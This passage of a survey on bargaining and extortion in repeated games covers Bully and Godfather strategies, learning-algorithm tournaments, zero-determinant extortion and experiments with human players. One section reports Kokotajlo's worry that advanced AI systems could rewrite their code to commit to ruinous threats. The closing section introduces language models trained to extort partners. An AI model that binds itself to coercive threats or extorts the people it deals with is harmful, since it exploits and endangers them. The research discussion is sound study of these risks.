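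With $10 to divide, a player who demands $7 gets it from a responsive partner but gets nothing from one who insists on $5. A player who insists on $5 gets it from responsive partners and from others who insist on $5. Demanding $7 therefore earns more on average only when enough partners are responsive.

Insistence does less well when the sum is uncertain. A player who insists on $5 will lose a deal if there is only $4 to share, while a responsive player can adjust. Ellingsen found that responsive behaviour survives when there is enough of this uncertainty. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995) writes that flexibility also has a drawback, because it attracts greed and so creates a chance of conflict.

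Littman and Stone suggest that Godfather, a strategy that insists on an even outcome, might be safer than Bully in Chicken, since two Godfathers would both yield. In a population of only Godfathers, each gets 3. A lone Bully would get 1, and a lone memoryless learner would get about 2.85, the same as Godfather gets against it, so neither could spread.

But Godfather would have trouble getting started among Bullies and followers. In the population with 66% Bullies, a lone Godfather would crash with the Bullies and average 2.85 with the followers, for about 1.63 overall, while the others average 1.81. So both populations are stable, and which one emerges depends on how many Godfathers there are at the start. Insisting on an even split also requires the players to agree on what counts as even, which is easy in Chicken but not in every game. Extortioners, unlike Godfathers, do badly against their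 own kind. Two of them in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting forever, and the same problem arises between trained agents.

### The race to commit first

So far, players could show their insistence only by crashing. A player that can make a binding commitment may win without any crashes, provided it commits first and the other player sees the commitment in advance. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other's only sensible choice is to yield.

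Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can start a dangerous race. He considers players who choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such players are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation.

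For Kokotajlo, who commits "first" depends on what each player knows when it commits, not necessarily on who commits earlier in time. A player that has learned of another's commitment will adapt to it, so each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done. Two players may then both commit without knowing what the other has done, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Both would benefit from learning more before deciding, but each can gain an advantage by deciding early.

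Suppose each driver in Chicken can either commit to going straight without looking or wait and see, and two drivers who both wait will both yield. If the gain from winning rather than both yielding equals the loss from crashing rather than giving way, committing blind is better when the other driver is less than 50% likely to have committed too. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a version in which, compared with mutual yielding, each driver loses 10 in a crash, the winner gains 1, and a driver who gives way loses 1. This lowers the limit to 10%. More destructive conflicts make players more cautious, but a player who thinks the other has probably not committed yet can still be tempted to commit.

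Kokotajlo worries about this mainly because of advanced AI systems. Most people can't bind themselves to carry out a ruinous threat, but a program might do so by changing its own code, and it might also be able to prove that it had. He argues that being clever wouldn't necessarily lead such systems to better commitments, because the race to commit first pushes them to act before they have thought the matter through. He concedes that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but doubts that restraints such as reputation and fear of retaliation would work as well on AI systems. He states these claims strongly but holds them tentatively.

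A commitment can only influence a player who sees and believes it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who notices in time that the other is blindfolded has no reason to throw out the steering wheel. But the blindfolded driver has to guess what the other will do, and if both drivers guess wrongly, they crash. Refusing to look is therefore a commitment too, and it also works best when it comes early and is easy to see.

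Clifton notes that transparency can help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, which makes simultaneous commitments less likely. But a doomsday device is useful as a threat only if the rival can find out about it, so transparency also makes building one more attractive. Clifton leaves open when each effect is stronger.

A player can also decide in advance not to be moved by other players' early commitments. A would-be bully that knows this gains nothing by committing to a lopsided demand. In Chicken, suppose the resister always goes straight against a bully, and that a bully who learns of this policy in time will agree to mutual yielding. The resister would get 1.5 by giving in to a bully. By resisting, it gets 3 from every bully it deters and 1 from every bully that has already committed, so resistance is worthwhile if it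 deters more than a quarter of them.

The main disagreement is over whether it would deter that many. On the optimistic view, sensible players will expect resistance and won't make such demands. The opposing view is that a bully can reason the same way about the resister. If the bully ignores the resister's policy and commits anyway, the resister may be the one to adapt. Each is then counting on the other to give way, and if neither does, they crash.

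A waiting period before commitments become binding would prevent some of these crashes. Each player could announce a commitment, see what the others had announced, and then confirm or withdraw its own. The players would still have to settle who withdraws when two announcements clash, and the waiting period would not affect commitments that were already binding when they adopted it.

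## Tournaments across many games

Littman and Stone tried Bully against two learners in four games. A tournament is a harder test because each entrant plays all the others in many games and can't count on partners or games that happen to suit it. The main tournaments date from 2004 to 2017. Their entrants are small algorithms such as Q-learning and fictitious play, not large neural networks, so the rankings are evidence about these learning rules but little evidence about today's AI systems.

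### An algorithm that can lead, follow or play safe

Crandall describes three criteria that Powers and Shoham set for a good learner. It should earn almost as much as the best response would against a chosen class of partners. It should do almost as well against a copy of itself as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. It should also earn at least about its security level against any player.

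The Meta algorithm switches between three ways of playing. The first resembles fictitious play and best-responds to the partner's past behaviour. The second, much like Bully, keeps playing for an outcome that favours Meta. The third plays for the security level. Meta chooses among them based on its own past payoffs and how the partner's mix of actions has changed over time.

Powers and Shoham compared eleven algorithms, four of which played fixed strategies, on randomly generated games from 21 families. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and the score was the average payoff over the last 20,000. According to Zawadzki and colleagues, Meta was nearly optimal against itself, came close to the best response against fixed strategies, and always earned about its security level or more.

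Zawadzki and colleagues also point out that researchers mostly design such experiments to promote a new algorithm. In their own tournament, where Meta was just another entrant, it did less well. It earned at least its security level in 97.7% of its matches against Q-learning, but in only 68.0% of those against fictitious play. In a family of games called Grab the Dollar, Meta was not among the best entrants, even though it draws on strategies like fictitious play and the insistent strategy Determined, which were. Their version of Meta may have been weaker than the original, because they used a different formula to detect changes in the partner's behaviour and did not tune its settings.

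### How Determined fared

Zawadzki and colleagues ran a tournament in which eleven algorithms played each other and copies of themselves in 600 games, for a total of 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds each. The insistent strategy among them was Determined, which always plays its part in the single-round equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff. The games came from 13 families and gave each player between two and ten actions. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, and only the last 10,000 rounds counted.

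Plain Q-learning came first with an average of 0.714. A newer algorithm, $RV_{\sigma(t)}$, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that bring higher rewards, averaged 0.710, and a player that chose at random averaged 0.480. The difference between the top two was too small to be meaningful, but both scored significantly higher than every other entrant, including Determined.

Determined was among the best entrants in seven of the 13 families of games, including arms races, wars of attrition and a varied set of two-action games. Q-learning was among the best in ten. Determined was not among the best in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is one of the worst outcomes for both players and Determined plays that equilibrium in every round. It was also not among the best in dispersion games, which reward players for choosing different actions.

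Determined's results also depended on the partner. No entrant did significantly better than Determined against Q-learning or against three algorithms that move gradually towards higher payoffs. Determined did better than all the others against $RV_{\sigma(t)}$. But five entrants, all able to adapt, did better against Determined than it did against itself. Determined also tended to earn less against fictitious play than against other partners, which is more surprising because fictitious play adapts too.

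Zawadzki and colleagues treated the choice among all eleven algorithms as a game, as the previous section did for Bully and a follower, using the average payoffs from their tournament. They resampled their results many times to see which equilibria were robust. In 90.2% of the samples, the only equilibrium without randomisation was for both players to choose Q-learning. In the other 9.8%, one player chose Determined and the other Q-learning. Across this collection of games, a player facing a Q-learner therefore gains little or nothing by choosing Determined over Q-learning.

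Although Determined did badly against itself overall, two Determined players formed an equilibrium in seven of the 13 families of games when Zawadzki and colleagues looked at each family separately. This is because many of the games give two insistent players nothing to disagree about. In 58.5% of the games there was only one equilibrium, and in others a single equilibrium was best for both players. Zawadzki and colleagues expect that games with more equilibria would give different results. Since most of the games were not bargaining problems like Chicken, an average over all of them is weak evidence about lopsided bargains.

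The design favoured entrants that learn slowly. The score left out the first 90,000 rounds, so points lost while learning or in early stand-offs didn't count. By the time scoring began, the Q-learner had also practically stopped exploring, so it no longer lost points to random moves as Littman and Stone's learners did. Q-learning was also easy to set up, with only three settings, while some rivals had many more that nobody had tuned for these games.

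### Choosing a role during play

An expert algorithm has a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and learns during the game which one to use. Like Meta, it doesn't have to settle on leading or following in advance. Crandall gave his algorithms both kinds of expert, with four leaders and eight followers in the prisoner's dilemma.

His leaders punish more precisely than Godfather, which stops punishing after a single round of compliance. Each leader keeps a running total of what the partner has gained by deviating from the target. Suppose the target is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 0.6, and the partner defects alone and gets 1. The leader adds the partner's gain of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1 to the total, bringing it to 0.5. It then defects, which limits the partner to at most 0.2 a round, or 0.4 less than the target. The total falls to 0.1 after one round of punishment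 and to zero after two, so the leader goes back to cooperating.

Crandall tested four ways of choosing among the experts, called Exp3, UCB1, EEE and S. Each played twelve partners in ten games, including Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. The partners were four fixed strategies, including Bully and Godfather, four reinforcement learners, and the four expert algorithms themselves. Crandall measured disappointment (policy regret) against the best of the experts.

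Over the first 1,000 rounds, S usually had the lowest disappointment, and Exp3 had the highest against every partner. With payoffs from 0 to 1, only S brought its average disappointment below 0.05 against all four fixed strategies. None of the four algorithms did well against the reinforcement learners in that time. The algorithms' disappointment rose quickly over the first 50 to 200 rounds, then fell slowly or levelled off. A leader often has to keep to its demand for many rounds before a learner gives way, so an algorithm that is still trying out its experts may drop the right one too soon.

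Algorithms that give in to Bully immediately have the lowest disappointment, so designers who select algorithms by this measure will choose ones that make bullying profitable.

### S++

Crandall went on to design a method for narrowing down the experts, and adding it to S produced the algorithm S++. S++ has an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it believes it can achieve. It only considers experts whose potential payoff is at least that high. It follows one of these for $m$ rounds and then updates its aspiration level $\alpha$ using the average payoff $R$ it has just received:

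$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda^m \alpha + (1-\lambda^m)R.$$

The learning parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 make the aspiration level change more slowly. Roughly, S++ keeps using an expert if its payoff is at least the aspiration level and otherwise tries others.

Suppose S++ plays Chicken with an initial aspiration level of 3.5 and $\lambda^m = 0.9$. Only an expert that insists on going straight could earn that much, so S++ starts by bullying. If the partner also goes straight, each trial pays 1, and the aspiration level falls to 3.25, then 3.03, then 2.82. S++ can now select experts that aim for mutual yielding, which pays 3. If the partner is another S++, its aspiration level will have fallen too. Once both yield, each earns more than its aspiration level and has no reason to change.

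*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of Chicken in which S++, playing a copy of itself, first tried to bully its partner and then switched to fair experts when that failed. Against Bully, it learned to give way. It kept bullying MBRL-2, a reinforcement learner, because MBRL-2 came to accept it. The simpler algorithm S did not do this consistently. So S++ splits the gains evenly only with partners that can't be bullied and don't bully it first.

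### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 games

Crandall and colleagues then entered S++ in a much larger tournament with 24 other algorithms, including Bully, Godfather, Q-learning and several regret minimisers. The tournament covered all 144 types of two-player game in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. Matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

They ranked the entrants on six measures:

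- the average payoff over all games and partners
- the share of partners against which an entrant earned more than any other entrant would have
- the entrant's worst result relative to the others
- its share of a population in which successful algorithms spread over 10,000 generations
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two measures

The table gives the ranks of six entrants on three of these measures, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The last column gives each entrant's average rank over all six measures and all three game lengths.

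| Algorithm | Average payoff | Worst result | Evolving population | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 | 7, 3, 2 | 4.8 |
| Fictitious play | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 16 | 3, 12, 15 | 8.1 |
| Q-learning | 17, 17, 7 | 17, 18, 7 | 19, 18, 7 | 14.4 |
| Godfather | 11, 14, 22 | 11, 16, 23 | 8, 8, 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 | 19, 23, 11 | 16, 23, 6 | 15, 23, 12 | 17.2 |

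S++ was the only algorithm near the top on every measure at every game length, and it never ranked below second. Bully had the third-best mean rank. Although Bully never adapts, in the longest games it tied with S++ for the highest average payoff and was the best choice against the largest share of partners.

Bully's average rank improved as the games got longer, probably because slow learners need time to give way. The Q-learner in the earlier example gave way only after about 160 crashes, which is more than the number of rounds in the shortest matches. Over 50,000 rounds, the payoff lost in those crashes hardly matters.

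Bully's worst result, however, fell from 7th to 20th. Extra rounds don't help Bully against a partner that never gives way, but they give other entrants more time to find a good reply to that partner. Someone who knew that most partners would be learners might still choose Bully for a long game, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who needed to avoid a bad match.

Godfather fell from 11th to 22nd. Crandall and colleagues say that fixed strategies like this one do badly in long games because they don't adapt to the partner, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Bully doesn't adapt either and rose to first. One difference is that memoryless learners readily give way to Bully but often fail to learn what Godfather rewards. Ranks are also relative, so Godfather could have fallen simply because learners such as Q-learning had caught up.

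The regret minimisers did poorly overall. Exp3, GIGA-WoLF and WMA had mean ranks of 17.2, 18.1 and 19.2. Exp3's best placing was 6th, on the worst-result measure in the longest games. This fits its guarantee, which limits how badly it can do but takes many rounds to have much effect.

The earlier tournament had different results. Q-learning came first, and $RV_{\sigma(t)}$, which has a no-regret guarantee, came a close second. Q-learning also had the lowest regret, at 0.008 a round, despite having no such guarantee. The difference between the tournaments is probably partly due to timing. Zawadzki and colleagues ignored the first 90,000 rounds, while Crandall and colleagues counted payoffs from the start in much shorter matches. In the 2017 tournament, Q-learning rose from 17th place to 7th between 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The games, settings and other entrants also differed, so neither tournament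 settles which learning rule is better in general.

### How the entrants decide the winner

A small tournament in Chicken shows how much a strategy's success depends on the other players. Suppose there are ten players, each a memoryless Q-learner (a follower), a Bully or a Godfather, and each also plays a copy of itself. Most of the payoffs are Littman and Stone's averages. Two Bullies crash in every round, and a Bully and a Godfather crash in every round after the first, so players in both pairings get about 1 each. Two Godfathers get 3 each.

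| Field | Follower's average | Bully's average | Godfather's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 followers, 1 Bully, 1 Godfather | 2.39 | 2.90 | 2.68 |
| 2 followers, 1 Bully, 7 Godfathers | 2.63 | 1.48 | 2.77 |
| 2 followers, 7 Bullies, 1 Godfather | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.57 |

Each strategy wins in one field, even though no player changes its behaviour between fields. Bully wins when most of the others are followers. Among Godfathers it comes last, because it crashes in most of its matches. Among Bullies, the followers do best because they give way and earn 1.475. With no other Bullies in the field, a Bully would earn less than a Godfather once Godfathers made up more than about 21% of the field.

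The 25 entrants of the 2017 tournament were most like the first row. About three quarters of them could adapt to their partner, and only one was Bully, so Bully met itself in at most one match in 25. Bully could also exploit the overall winner, S++, which gave way to it in Chicken. A second or third copy of Bully might well have changed the ranking. In the 2008 tournament, Determined met itself in one match in eleven. Meta also had a stubborn mode, and AWESOME sometimes played its part in a fixed equilibrium.

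The choice of games has a similar effect. Bully has no advantage over Godfather in a prisoner's dilemma, and all sensible strategies should reach the same outcome in a game where one outcome is best for both players. A tournament that included only Chicken would make insistence look both more profitable and more dangerous than a tournament that averaged over 144 types of game.

### What the scores measure

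A round-robin average estimates what an entrant would earn if it met each of the others equally often. This is the right measure for a designer who expects that mix of partners, but a different mix can reverse the ranking. The average can also be hard to interpret on its own. Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2006), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ask whether an average reward of 0.5 is good or bad, which depends on the rewards available in the games. Their testing program, an earlier version of the one used for the 2008 tournament, had each pair of algorithms play every game twice, swapping seats, so that no entrant benefited from the better position.

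Counting head-to-head wins rewards a player for lowering its partner's payoff, even when that lowers its own payoff too. Lipson and Leyton-Brown count a win whenever one player's payoff in a round is higher than the other's. They warn that this assumes players want to beat their partners, when each should care only about its own payoff. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight never gets less than the partner, so Bully never loses a round. It would finish ahead or level in every match of the small tournament above, including in the two fields where it came last on points. Two Godfathers who earn 3 each in every round would never win a round against each other.

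Under evolutionary scoring, entrants that do well become more common, so each has to cope with a population that its own success helps to create. Axelrod tested prisoner's dilemma strategies this way, and Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007) ran an evolutionary tournament that compared learning and non-learning algorithms.

Evolution can reverse the result of a round robin. Suppose a large population starts with the proportions in the first row of the table (80% followers, 10% Bullies and 10% Godfathers), and each type spreads according to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Bullies earn the most at first, and their share rises to about a quarter. But as Bullies and Godfathers replace followers, Bullies meet fewer partners that give way, and their share shrinks until Godfathers take over the whole population.

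The outcome here also depends on the starting population. If it starts with 98% followers, 1% Bullies and 1% Godfathers, the Bullies spread so much faster that they drive out the Godfathers. The population then settles at the mixture of Bullies and followers described in the previous section.

In the 2017 tournament, Bully ranked second in the evolving population when matches lasted 50,000 rounds. S++ may have helped it survive. S++ can spread because two S++ players cooperate with each other. It also gives way to Bully, so Bully would still have opponents to exploit as S++ spread, but not if Godfathers spread instead. The ranks alone can't confirm this because they don't show each algorithm's share of the population.

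### Adding people and messages

S++ did well against other algorithms but less well with people. In four repeated games, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Crandall and colleagues found that S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other.

S# is a version of S++ that can send and respond to short messages at the start of each round. Its designers added the messages because they suspected that talk was the missing ingredient. S# can propose a plan, threaten to punish a partner that departs from it, and say when the punishment is over. When its partner proposes a plan, S# favors experts that fit the plan. The messages don't directly change the payoffs or bind either player.

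In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a third game against each other and S# without knowing who their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. S# made more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and gave less praise. Participants still rated S#'s use of messages about as highly as other people's, and many couldn't tell whether they were playing a program.

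Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people did. S# usually carried out the plans it announced and rarely abandoned cooperation once it was under way. Many people broke their promises or tried to gain by abandoning successful cooperation, and those who abandoned it almost always ended up with lower payoffs.

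## Extortion in prisoner's dilemma contests and against people

Bully gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner that adapts also defects. Researchers therefore have to use extortion to test whether unfair demands benefit the player making them in this game. In theory, an extortioner with a factor of 3 averages 3.73 against a partner that always cooperates, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. In practice, the benefit depends on how many partners cooperate that readily.

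### Winning matches and scoring points

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers to enter programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entrant, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504 points a match. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, whose designers had seen an analysis of the first.

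Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It won the first tournament without winning a match. They found no significant correlation between match wins and points among the 15 programs. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

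A program called Joss had the opposite record to tit-for-tat. Joss copies its partner's last move but occasionally defects after the partner has cooperated. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024), this comes very close to extortion with a factor of 1.24. In Rapoport and colleagues' printed match scores, Joss outscored 12 of its 14 rivals and tied with the other two. (Their text credits the 12 wins to another program, FE, but FE's scores show only ten.) Joss still came 12th on points. It beat tit-for-tat by 230 to 225 in a match where each could have had 600.

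Axelrod's result also depended on his format. Rapoport and colleagues took his match scores, split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments. But the eight programs that were never the first to defect won 99.7% between them, so the advantage of starting out cooperatively depended less on the format than tit-for-tat's own success did.

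In 2012, Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament with 19 strategies, including Extort-2, an extortioner with a factor of 2, and their own generous strategy, ZD-GTFT-2. When Knight and colleagues reran it with 2,000 rounds per match, Extort-2 won many matches, but ZD-GTFT-2 won few. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, note that some zero-determinant strategies reportedly succeeded in the original tournament, but that this has not generally held in later work.

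Knight and colleagues then entered both strategies in a tournament of 204 strategies from an open-source library, which anyone can use to repeat the matches.

| Strategy | Rank on points | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
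| Extort-4 (factor of 4) | 201 | 1.82 | 87% | 70% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Littman and Stone's Bully plays "Always defect" in this game. (The library also contains a different strategy named Bully.) Extortion earned hardly more than plain defection. Most of the other strategies did not cooperate fully in response to Extort-2, which spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection.

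### Measuring extortion in actual play

The strategies at the top of the table follow no extortion formula, but they may still extort some of their partners. To find out, Knight and colleagues count how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. This gives observed values for the four probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$ that define an extortioner. They then look for the closest match of the kind Press and Dyson described:

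$$\text{SSE} = \min_{\alpha,\beta}\,\sum_{s}\bigl(\tilde p_s - \alpha g_s - \beta h_s\bigr)^2, \qquad \chi = -\frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\tilde p$ stands for the four numbers $p_1-1$, $p_2-1$, $p_3$ and $p_4$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the player's and the partner's gains over mutual defection in outcome $s$. SSE, the sum of squared errors, is the distance from the best match, and $\chi$ is the factor of that match. A player is extorting if the distance is close to zero and the factor is above 1. A player that always defects has a distance of only 0.06, but it isn't extorting because its best match has a negative factor. A player that always cooperates isn't extorting either, because its distance is 1.235.

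The measure uses only observed moves, so it applies to strategies with any length of memory, and its value can differ from one partner to the next. Extort-2 had nearly the same low distance against almost everyone. The highest scorers had large distances against each other, because they mostly cooperated, but smaller ones against many of the weaker entrants. Training them to maximize points had produced strategies that extort partners who tolerate it and cooperate with those who don't.

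Glynatsi and colleagues studied what winning strategies had in common across 45,600 tournaments. They drew random groups from 195 strategies and varied the length of the matches. In some tournaments, moves could be changed by accident, and in others each match ended at random. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, but the researchers used the winners' behaviour to revise the advice Axelrod had drawn from his own results.

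| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious of the partner's score | Be a little envious |
| Never defect first | Follow this rule if matches are long or free of accidental moves |
| Return both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches, and forgive more when moves can go wrong |
| Don't be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| | Cooperate about as much as the other entrants do on average |

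The phrase "a little envious" partly reflects the distance measure. In the standard tournaments, strategies with smaller distances tended to finish higher, with a correlation of 0.47 between distance and rank. Glynatsi and colleagues take this as evidence that some extortion helps. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because tit-for-tat also has a distance of zero once a match has shown how it reacts to all four outcomes. Its factor is 1, so it retaliates without taking more than its partner. Strategies that keep cooperating with defectors have large distances and do badly, which could produce much of the correlation even if extortion brought no advantage.

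Strategies built to extort are missing from the top ranks. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that because these strategies try to exploit everyone and remember only one round, they can't return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong partner.

### Extortioners in evolving populations

Extortioners do worst when paired with each other. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so once both defect in the same round, they defect forever. Two copies of Extort-2 that start by cooperating reach this point after about ten rounds on average, and each gets a payoff of 1 in every round after that.

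Against players that always cooperate, extortion turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like Chicken. With an extortion factor of 3, the payoffs for each strategy are as follows:

| | Column always cooperates | Column extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Row always cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **Row extorts** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

Each strategy is the better reply to the other. If the more successful strategy spreads, a large population settles at four ninths extortioners, and everyone averages about 2.5.

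Tit-for-tat players upset this balance. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' gains equal in the long run, while an extortioner keeps its own gain three times its opponent's. Both can be true only if neither player gains anything, so each gets 1. A few tit-for-tat players in a population of extortioners earn 1 against extortioners, as extortioners do against one another, but 3 against other tit-for-tat players, so they spread.

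Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze proved in 2013 that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using one can't keep out newcomers with a different strategy. They suggested that a strategy with a longer memory might do better by recognising its own kind, cooperating with it and extorting others. Knight and colleagues found that some of the trained strategies in their tournament behave this way.

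Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), conclude that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation to emerge. The payoffs above show how this could happen. In a population where everyone always defects, a lone cooperator gets 0 from each partner and dies out. An extortioner gets 1, the same as the defectors, so its numbers can grow by chance. Once extortioners are common, a cooperator gets 1.91 from each of them, while extortioners get only 1 from each other, so cooperators can spread.

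Extortion is much more likely to succeed if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Extortionate hosts then never play each other, and the microbes that spread are those that cooperate best with them. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund write that extortion can allow hosts to enslave their microbes. The hosts also have to change more slowly than the microbes, as in the Red King effect, or they may adapt to the microbes instead.

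Very small populations favour extortion for another reason. Each player makes up a large share of its rivals' opponents, so it can get ahead by holding their scores down. Suppose two players in a group of three extort with a factor of 3 and the third always cooperates. Each extortioner gets 1 from the other and 3.73 from the cooperator, for a total of 4.73, while the cooperator gets only 3.82. The extortioners can therefore take over the group, although all three players would then get 1 a round. In a group of four extortioners and one cooperator, the cooperator's total of 7.64 already exceeds each extortioner's 6.73.

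### People facing extortionate programs

Unlike simple learners and evolving populations, people may care about fairness as well as money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two programs extorted, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, like Stewart and Plotkin's strategy, and used the same factors. The students didn't know how long the game would last or whether they were playing a person or a program. They earned 10 cents for each point in the usual payoff table.

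A student would have earned the most against any of the four programs by always cooperating. If students had done so, the strong extortioner would have averaged about 3.7 points a round, but it averaged 1.92. The mild extortioner averaged 2.08, and the two generous programs averaged 2.35 and 2.37. Both extortioners still earned more than the students they played. Judging by their total pay, students facing the strong extortioner averaged about 1.3 points, while those facing the strongly generous program averaged about 2.8.

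The extortioners did badly because students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners went from 30% to 40%, which was not a statistically significant change. A third of the students playing against extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

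Hilbe and colleagues describe these refusals as costly punishment. When a student cooperated 10 percentage points less often, the student lost 0.11 points a round and the strong extortioner lost 0.29. They doubt that the students were merely slow to learn, because the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues found that payoff-seeking alone can't explain how people behave when money and fairness conflict.

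Some of the gap could still come from a habit of copying the partner's last move. Students cooperated in 81% of rounds after their partner had cooperated and in 22% otherwise. The generous programs opened by cooperating and the extortionate ones by defecting. A student who always copied would have cooperated throughout with a generous program but soon become stuck in mutual defection with an extortioner, without noticing that the bargain was unfair.

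### When people know it is a program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether the students in Germany had needed more time or more information. In their experiment, 256 students in China played against the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. Some played 60 rounds and others 500. Half were told that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and the rest only that it was fixed. Each combination of program, length and information had 32 participants.

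| | Told it was a program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference | Generous program earned more |
| **500 rounds** | Extortionate program earned more (2.94 against 2.26) | Generous program earned more |

Extortion came out ahead only when people had both the time and the information. In that condition, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The ratio the program enforces implies that these students averaged about 1.65 points a round. Among students who played 500 rounds without being told, cooperation with the extortioner fell over time, so extra experience alone did not increase cooperation.

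The information may have made people care less about fairness because a machine was getting the larger share. It may also have made them realise that a fixed program, like Press and Dyson's extortioner that has stopped adjusting its strategy, would never improve its offer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants learned from the same instruction that the opponent was a program and that it was fixed. Wang and colleagues ask whether a human opponent known to use a fixed strategy would have the same effect.

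A person gains slightly more by cooperating with the extortioner than with the generous program. Against the extortioner, a person who always cooperates gets 1.91 a round and one who always defects gets 1, a difference of 0.91. Against the generous program, they get 3 and 2.23, a difference of 0.77. The generous program itself gets only 0.69 when its partner always defects, so a few people who kept defecting could lower its average a great deal. In the long, informed games, people cooperated with the two programs about equally often (68% and 65%), but the generous program's scores varied more.

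Extortion therefore succeeded in this experiment partly because its rival was weak. The extortioner averaged 3.13 points per round in the last 60 rounds, but over all 500 it averaged slightly less than the 3 points that steady mutual cooperation earns. Wang and colleagues did not test a program like tit-for-tat, which cooperates but punishes defection in full, so their result doesn't show that extortion is better than a firm and fair strategy.

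### People who extort each other

Programs have an advantage over most people in extortion because they can be written never to change their strategy. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In those games, the extortioner had no reason to change strategy when the partner played their best reply. In other games, cooperation broke down.

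Outside rewards and unequal power can also make extortion profitable. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), Becks and Milinski report that people who played like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less from the game itself than generous players did. They earned more than generous players only when a €10 bonus for competitive success was added. Their partners kept defecting to punish them, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

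*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports an experiment in which one member of each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners, and they averaged 27.1 cents a round compared with 22.1 for the other 16. The extortioners' partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. They still cooperated at least as often as the fairer players' partners, perhaps because they could be replaced if they refused.

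## Trained agents and language models that learn to extort

Programmers wrote Bully, Godfather and the extortionate programs by hand. An agent trained only to raise its own reward can also learn such strategies through opponent shaping, which accounts for how the agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. The first opponent-shaping method dates from 2017, and by 2025 researchers had used the idea to train language models.

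### LOLA and the partner's next step

A naive learner is a follower that changes its behaviour in whichever direction raises its own payoff fastest. Suppose each player's behaviour depends on one number, $\theta_1$ for the learner and $\theta_2$ for the partner, and their average payoffs are $V_1$ and $V_2$. The naive learner moves $\theta_1$ in proportion to $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_1$.

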